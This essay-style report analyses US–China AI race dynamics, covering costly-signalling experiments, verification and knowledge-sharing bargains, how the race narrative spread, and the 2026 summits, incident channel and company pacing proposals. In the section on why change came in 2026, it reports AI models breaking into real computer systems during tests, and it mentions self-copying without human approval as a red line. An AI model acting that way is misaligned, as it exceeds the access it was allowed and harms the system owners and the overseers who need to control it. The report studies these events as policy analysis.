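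A later exchange went further. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. By then the Cold War was ending, and both leaders worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country broke up. They arranged no inspections, so American officials could not confirm how many weapons Moscow had destroyed.

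### Which costly signals people believe

A government choosing a reassuring step also has to know what its rival will find convincing. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four ways in which a signal can be costly. The examples below apply his categories to a promise to hold back:

- **Sunk costs:** the government pays now and can't get the money back, as when it destroys finished missiles.
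- **Tied hands:** it pays only if it breaks its word, as when voters would punish it for doing so.
- **Instalments:** it commits itself to future payments, such as ten years of funding for foreign inspectors.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays now but recovers the money if it keeps its word, like a deposit.

Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and that its signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

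| Type of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalments | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the country could recover it. For the other types, the scores at a cost of 2 were slightly lower than at 0, though these differences could be due to chance. A half-hearted signal may suggest that the sender isn't willing to do more. High costs clearly helped except with instalments, where the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 was not statistically significant. (The wording differed between rows, so it is safer to compare scores within a row.)

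These were threats, and people may judge promises differently. If the pattern also holds for promises, a deposit would be a good way to begin. Two AI companies could each pay a large sum to a third party and get it back after a year if inspectors found no forbidden training. This would suit companies better than great powers, which would have trouble finding a third party able to withhold their money.

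Senders can also overestimate how much their sacrifices impress others. In earlier experiments that Quek describes on his University of Hong Kong page, determined players were more likely to send a costly signal, but their opponents didn't give way as the senders expected. A government that makes a painful concession should find out how its rival interpreted it before calling the rival ungrateful.

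A signal can go unnoticed. In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's categories to AI companies. They treated Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude as a costly signal that it did not want to speed up the race. But few outsiders knew of the delay at the time, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 anyway. Anthropic released Claude four months later.

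### Checking instead of trusting

Verification lets a government hold back without being sure of its rival's intentions, as long as it would discover cheating early enough to respond. In the worked game with a 50 percent chance of disaster, a government that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If inspectors expose the rival in time, the government can start racing too and get 2. If the chance of timely exposure is *d*, the trust required for restraint is 2(1 − *d*)/(3 − 2*d*). It falls from 67 percent without inspectors to 50 percent when *d* is 0.5 and 29 percent when *d* is 0.8.

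Inspection can help in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone doesn't work. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, a side that races while its rival holds back gets 8, compared with 6 for mutual restraint. But if inspectors expose the cheating in time, both sides race and the cheater gets only 3.2. If *d* is the chance of timely exposure, cheating is worth 8 − 4.8*d* on average, which is less than 6 once *d* exceeds about 0.42. Imperfect inspection can therefore be enough, but it has to be quick, which is difficult when the rival can hide its capabilities.

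The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how inspection can help sustain restraint. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The end of inspections left the two governments with fewer ways to settle the argument, though it didn't necessarily cause the violation.

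False alarms are a danger too. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly reporting a serious violation, the chance of at least one such report in ten years is about 40 percent. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for investigating a report before either side starts racing again. Officials also need to learn beforehand what an innocent anomaly looks like, which is one of the more practical things joint training could teach.

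### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Inspectors can detect cheating, but they don't give a laggard a reason to accept staying behind. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes that the leader share some of its technical knowledge if the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs.

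In the model, two states do research that produces useful discoveries, occasional accidents that harm both, and eventually a breakthrough in AI that ends the race. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. It keeps the final breakthrough. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets technology without doing research, and both face fewer accidents.

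Whether the two will agree depends on the size of the gap and the value of ordinary discoveries:

| Value of ordinary discoveries | When the sides can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Low | When the laggard is far enough behind, sometimes without any sharing |
| Middling, with a very valuable breakthrough | Only when the gap is neither too small nor too large |
| Very high | Never |

Whether the leader will share its discoveries in return for the laggard giving up the race depends on the gap between them. If the gap is too small, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is too large, the leader has little to fear and keeps its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind, but not one or three. When they make losing the race less harmful, no gap works, because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. Greater harm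 from accidents also gives the leader a reason to share, so teaching the leader about the danger can make a deal possible.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge would work. If the leader pays, its advantage keeps growing until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader more reason to keep its side of the deal until the breakthrough arrives. In other cases, only payments work.

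Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can also be possible with some secrecy, for instance if the breakthrough is a long way off. They examine one version in which the laggard can do hidden research and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. In the second, the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals, so the laggard can tell if one is late. Neither version covers the case where both sides can hide their actions, as real rivals may.

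Their historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft because it offered them little in return for forgoing the bomb. The final text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 could build them. Alliances and security guarantees account for some of this restraint. There is also evidence that receiving civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to seek weapons, and some historians doubt that the treaty was ever meant as a trade of technology for restraint.

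The comparison is even weaker for a race between great powers. China and France, which already had the bomb, stayed out of the treaty until 1992, when they joined as recognised nuclear powers. A great power that expects AI to decide the future balance of power may not give up pursuing the breakthrough in exchange for a steady supply of older discoveries, especially since it would have no leverage over the leader once the breakthrough came. The bargain looks more promising for states that have little chance of winning, or for a narrower exchange in which the leader shares safety methods and the laggard gives up one especially dangerous line of research.

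### Lowering the price of backing down

A leader who accepts any of these arrangements may look weak at home. The experiment on territorial concessions described earlier, from Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* (2018), found that a Chinese leader in a hypothetical conflict with Japan could also make a concession more acceptable by threatening economic sanctions instead of force. American military threats made concessions less popular, so Quek and Johnston conclude that an American policy of forcing China to back down by making a crisis more damaging could leave its leaders less room to back down.

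A retreat over disputed islands is easier for the public to see, and probably more upsetting, than a slower AI programme. But a government that demands a public surrender on AI could create the same problem. It would do better to let its rival say it chose restraint for its own safety or development.

Leaders can also call a retreat a victory. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Koo and Quek, 2024) tested such claims in China during the trade war with the United States. Some descriptions of a concession made people feel that China had won and reduced public disapproval of the government for backing down. But this benefit could disappear when the United States described the outcome in the same way, even if the United States was the one backing down.

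The 2025 trade talks show how easily the two governments can get into this position. In *China Is Winning Trump's Trade War*, Liu (2025) describes President Trump presenting temporary measures as a deal that benefited America, while China believed it was winning. Rivals negotiating over AI could agree in advance on what each will say, so that each celebrates a different achievement. One might stress that it had protected its lead, and the other that it had gained access to safety technology.

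Secrecy can help one leader at the other's expense. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev kept this secret, so he appeared to have backed down for very little. When his colleagues ousted him two years later, his handling of Cuba was among their complaints.

Presenting restraint well at home doesn't necessarily protect a leader's reputation abroad. Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago studied this in Japan using a real dispute with China. Methods that made backing down less unpopular with the leader's own public also led that public to see less damage to the country's reputation, but they generally didn't change how foreigners judged it. A leader who worries that a rival will see restraint as weakness therefore needs to do more than present it well at home.

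Public education can help by making voters less likely to punish restraint. The table below adds inspectors to the earlier example of a leader who personally loses or gains 0.5 by holding back when the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It gives the trust required for restraint:

| Chance of exposing a cheat in time | Voters punish restraint | Voters are indifferent | Voters reward restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
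| 0% | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 29% | None |

Good inspectors and supportive voters do more together than either does alone. But if the leader loses 1 or more by holding back, even perfect inspection isn't enough. Besides warning about the technology, a public campaign should therefore explain what the rival has agreed to do, how inspectors would notice cheating and how the government would respond, so that voters can tell a safeguarded agreement from a surrender.

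Governments can do some of this teaching themselves. In survey experiments in China, Samuel Chan and Quek found that official arguments could make people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though their feelings about it didn't always change. The arguments worked less well on highly patriotic people unless the government was obviously trying to persuade them. These people may have been willing to follow a clear official lead, which would be harder to provide where parties compete to look tough.

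Voters who value restraint can also make a leader's promise more believable abroad. Quek found that leaders lose support if they enter a conflict after promising not to fight, partly for breaking their word and partly because they lose the credit they had earned for being peaceful. If a rival can see that voters would react similarly to a broken promise on AI, it has a reason to believe the promise. Voters then have to support leaders who hold back and turn against those who cheat, but they can punish cheating only if someone tells them when their own government does it.

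## Applying the tests to the United States and China on AI

The United States and China have taken few of these steps on AI. But in 2026 their governments began official talks about its dangers, and leading American companies began to propose limits on their own progress, which are the kinds of changes advocates of education hope for.

How much education can achieve here depends partly on how the race began. Better information might undo some of the harm if companies and think tanks persuaded Washington that it was in a race, but it will do less if the two countries have a real conflict of interest.

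### Who taught Washington that there was a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because belief in a race would lead people to cut corners and avoid cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the race for decisive advantage a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. The supposed prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people.

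Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how the idea spread:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
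- In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Broad American controls on chip exports to China followed in October 2022.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed a Californian bill on safety testing, partly because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

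Companies have used the same story to support opposite policies. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. It is suspicious that each company's plan for beating China is also good for its business, though people can sincerely agree about a rival and disagree about how to beat it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) adds that politicians like the story because it is simple, and that both politicians and companies use it to argue against safety rules.

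Some of the people behind the chip controls worried about catastrophe, not profits. Jason Matheny, for example, studied threats to human survival at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission and then the White House. For these people, as for some founders of AI companies, learning how powerful AI might become was a reason to make sure the right side built it first.

Transformer provides strong evidence that companies promoted the race, but weaker evidence that they caused American policy. Officials had their own intelligence on China and their own reasons to worry about its armed forces. Judging how much the companies mattered would require knowing what officials believed before companies lobbied them.

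### What China is trying to do

The race story is weakest on China's aims. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on getting existing AI into factories, hospitals and other workplaces. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but doesn't commit the country to any of them. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes an unofficial meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese expert said that some people in China were interested in AGI, but that it wasn't driving Communist Party policy.

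Beijing has not gathered the country's scarce computing power into one project, a step that would be hard to hide. This is better evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence than its public plans or an expert's remarks at a foreign meeting, because a government would leave a secret programme out of its plans and the expert might not know about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence.

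But "not yet" is an important qualification, and the two countries can be serious rivals without racing to superintelligence. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Trump's first term, criticised zero-sum talk about AI but accepted that both this plan and China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces gave Americans real reason to be uneasy. The heads of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI.

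The military worries don't depend on anyone's sales pitch either. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, but a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate may still be quicker to attack in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so each side can easily overestimate the other's capabilities.

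Washington therefore seems to have accepted a claim that is probably false, that China is racing to superintelligence, and an exaggerated version of a true one, that China is a serious military and economic rival. Correcting the first would make it easier for the United States to hold back, but it would not settle who should control Taiwan or whose army should have the better AI.

There may also be limited time to make the correction. In 2025 the American government published an AI plan that opened with the claim that the country was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant complained that the claim made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a false belief about a rival can become true.

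Another argument against racing, from Abiri, is that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gets little in return. The argument is sound if leaders care about a lasting lead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, closely matched teams that know each other's strength take the greatest risks, so the news that China has nearly caught up could just as easily frighten American leaders into going faster.

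### From scientists to presidents

Unofficial talks on AI began well before the official ones. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds since October 2019. The most tangible result is a glossary that gives both American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval.

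China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that such work grew even as official cooperation collapsed, because private foundations paid for it and neither government had to approve it. But this independence also left it with little influence. The Americans who attend the talks and those who brief Congress on China mostly belong to different professional circles, and there is no procedure for adopting the glossary's definitions in American technical standards. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes Americans wonder whether they are speaking for themselves.

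Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Little followed for a year and a half, and China Focus doubted that any official framework would emerge under President Trump. Then Trump and Xi met three times in 2026.

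| Meeting | What they agreed about AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To begin official talks | Nearly everything about the talks |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and what to tell each other |
| Shenzhen, November | According to the American side, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | What counts as taking part, and how anyone could check |

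Nothing in the table limits how fast either country develops AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The two governments also describe their agreements differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their accounts of the May summit and finds that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. In September, the White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews,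 2026), still uses "AI".

The difference matters more for the November pledge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account of the same meeting, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but the account mentions no military agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

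Even a clear pledge would be a weak signal, because outsiders could hardly tell whether a government was keeping it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by AI is technically involved in the decision, and the software may look the same whether or not anyone has to approve. A government would also be more tempted to break the pledge in a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that handing launch decisions to machines might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground.

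### What an incident channel can do

The incident channel is the most practical of the three agreements. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory breaks into an American power company, and officials in Washington initially see a 30 percent chance that Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that Beijing would report 60 percent of real accidents before the Americans noticed them, but would report only 5 percent of deliberate attacks that early, perhaps as a cover story.

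| What Beijing does | Chance that it ordered the break-in |
|---|---|
| Reports it before the Americans notice | 3% |
| Says nothing before the Americans notice | 50% |

An early call from Beijing would nearly remove the suspicion that the break-in was deliberate. But once a channel exists, silence looks worse than it would have without one, because Washington expects to hear about accidents. An explanation given after the Americans had found the break-in would be much less convincing, since a guilty government would offer one too. The two governments therefore need to agree on what they must report and how quickly, which they have not done.

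Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Better tests could prevent accidents, but they don't necessarily lead to restraint. In the worked game, reducing the chance of disaster from 50 to 35 percent turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The tests leave both countries better off if they were going to race anyway (a payoff of 2.6 each instead of 2), but might spoil an agreement to hold back if they were about to reach one.

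The reasons people give for holding talks can also weaken them. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who said that dialogue shows the United States China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and how to exploit them. That argument may persuade sceptical Americans, but Chinese officials can read it too. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining an advantage. American officials who meant the talks as reassurance may therefore have appeared to be losing.

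### What Trump said

Trump's public statements changed during the autumn, though not consistently in one direction. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Rendall and colleagues quote another of his remarks, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 4 October, he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported.

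In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. But he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reports.

Trump had gone from dismissing the danger to accepting that there was something to manage. His condition for guardrails is harder to interpret. A stag hunter would accept limits if China accepted them too. Trump asked only that the United States not fall far behind, and he could satisfy that condition by slowing China down instead of reaching an agreement with it.

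Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents held hands and hugged briefly, but reports no settlement of the dispute over chips.

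### The companies' proposals

AI companies have also begun to talk about slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the leading companies to control how fast the most advanced models improve, and scientists made their own appeal in an open letter. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

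A limit requires a metric, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that every laboratory already knows how to calculate.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A company at the limit could use this training to make its model much better at, say, breaking into computers without changing its perplexity.

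Kaplan's criticism is reasonable and not a refusal. Rivals who argue about how to measure a limit have at least begun to discuss having one. Publishing the figures was also a small concession, because it revealed something about Anthropic's progress to competitors. If every company did this regularly, each would notice sooner when another sped up. That would shorten the lag that makes cheating worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

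However, the figures are useful only if they cover unreleased models and outsiders can check them. An agreement also needs the least willing company to join. In August, Meta's Zuckerberg was still stressing the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Chinese companies would have to join too, or American companies could say they were holding back for nothing.

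### What has changed so far

The changes of 2026 look different across the four levels of outcome. There is no direct evidence about the first level, which is what leaders privately believe.

| Change | Level it has reached |
|---|---|
| Trump's acceptance of some guardrails | Stated support, with a condition |
| Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Stated support |
| The pledge on military AI | Stated support, until someone explains how it works |
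| Amodei's call, the scientists' letter and OpenAI's proposal | Stated support |
| Anthropic's publication of its figures | A choice with a modest price |
| The US–China dialogue and incident channel | Government action on communication, not on speed |
| Tighter American chip controls | Government action to slow the rival |

The last two rows are the only ones where governments have acted, and neither action slows down the government that took it. The dialogue can still be useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports analysts' view that the September summit brought no major breakthrough but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Similarly, the 1963 hotline left both sides better off even though it didn't limit either side's weapons.

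### Why the change came in 2026

An advocate of education would say that leaders learned about the danger. Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April raised concern in both governments, according to Chow, and they agreed to talk a month later. The chip controls don't disprove this explanation, since a leader who thinks AI is dangerous and doesn't trust China has a reason both to talk and to restrict chips. But a leader who has learned only that AI is powerful would want the chip controls too.

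The security incidents of the summer are another possible cause. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things. These incidents cannot explain why the talks began, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold them. By 21 July, the governments were planning them for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The incidents also did not quickly convince Trump, who spoke of a hoax five days after the last disclosure. But they may still have shaped the talks, since Bessent concentrated on an incident channel at the meetings just before the Washington summit, when such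 accidents were in the news.

American voters already preferred caution in December 2025, eleven months before Trump changed his tone, so public opinion alone can't explain why he changed it when he did. The congressional elections of November 2026 may have made him give it more attention, but they don't explain Xi's interest, since he faces no such elections.

There is good evidence that trade bargaining shaped at least the form of the talks. The two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Trump's main representative on AI is the treasury secretary. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI agreement alongside a $30 billion arrangement on tariffs and two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta. Leaders who want a successful summit need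 things to announce, and a dialogue on AI is one of the easiest to offer. This explains why they were inclined to agree, but not why they chose AI.

A more general thaw in relations could have the same effect. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also held three-way talks with Vladimir Putin on nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) says the meeting could prove to be a pivot in world history or a forgotten photo opportunity. If relations were improving on every subject, improvement on AI would need no separate explanation.

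Commercial interest is most relevant to the companies. A leading laboratory could gain from limits that stop others from catching up, or from a measure on which its own models look modest. It may also hope that an industry agreement will persuade Congress not to pass a stricter law. But a company can have these motives and still be right about the danger, so evidence that it would profit from a limit doesn't rule out learning.

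Several of these explanations are probably true at once. They do make different predictions:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the danger | Officials' private estimates of the danger rose before policy changed, and they accept limits on their own side | They lose interest once the summits are over |
| The summer's incidents | Internal papers on the channel cite them | Both sides had drafted the channel by July |
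| Public opinion | Politicians in close contests changed first | Those in safe seats changed just as much |
| Trade bargaining or a general thaw | The AI talks stop when other relations sour | The AI talks continue through a quarrel |
| Commercial interest | Each company supports only limits that hurt its rivals more | A leader accepts a limit that would bind it first |

Most of the private evidence will stay secret for years. Researchers could start collecting some of it now by asking officials and company staff every few months for confidential numerical forecasts, including the chance of a disaster and the chance that a rival would keep to an agreement. If a scandal or a new model changed these forecasts, researchers could see the change in the records instead of relying on what people later remembered believing.

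An early public test may come at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time that year. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. If they fail and the AI dialogue continues anyway, trade bargaining will look like a weaker explanation for the dialogue. The next serious AI accident would be a harder test, because one government would have to decide whether to report an embarrassing failure before the other found out.
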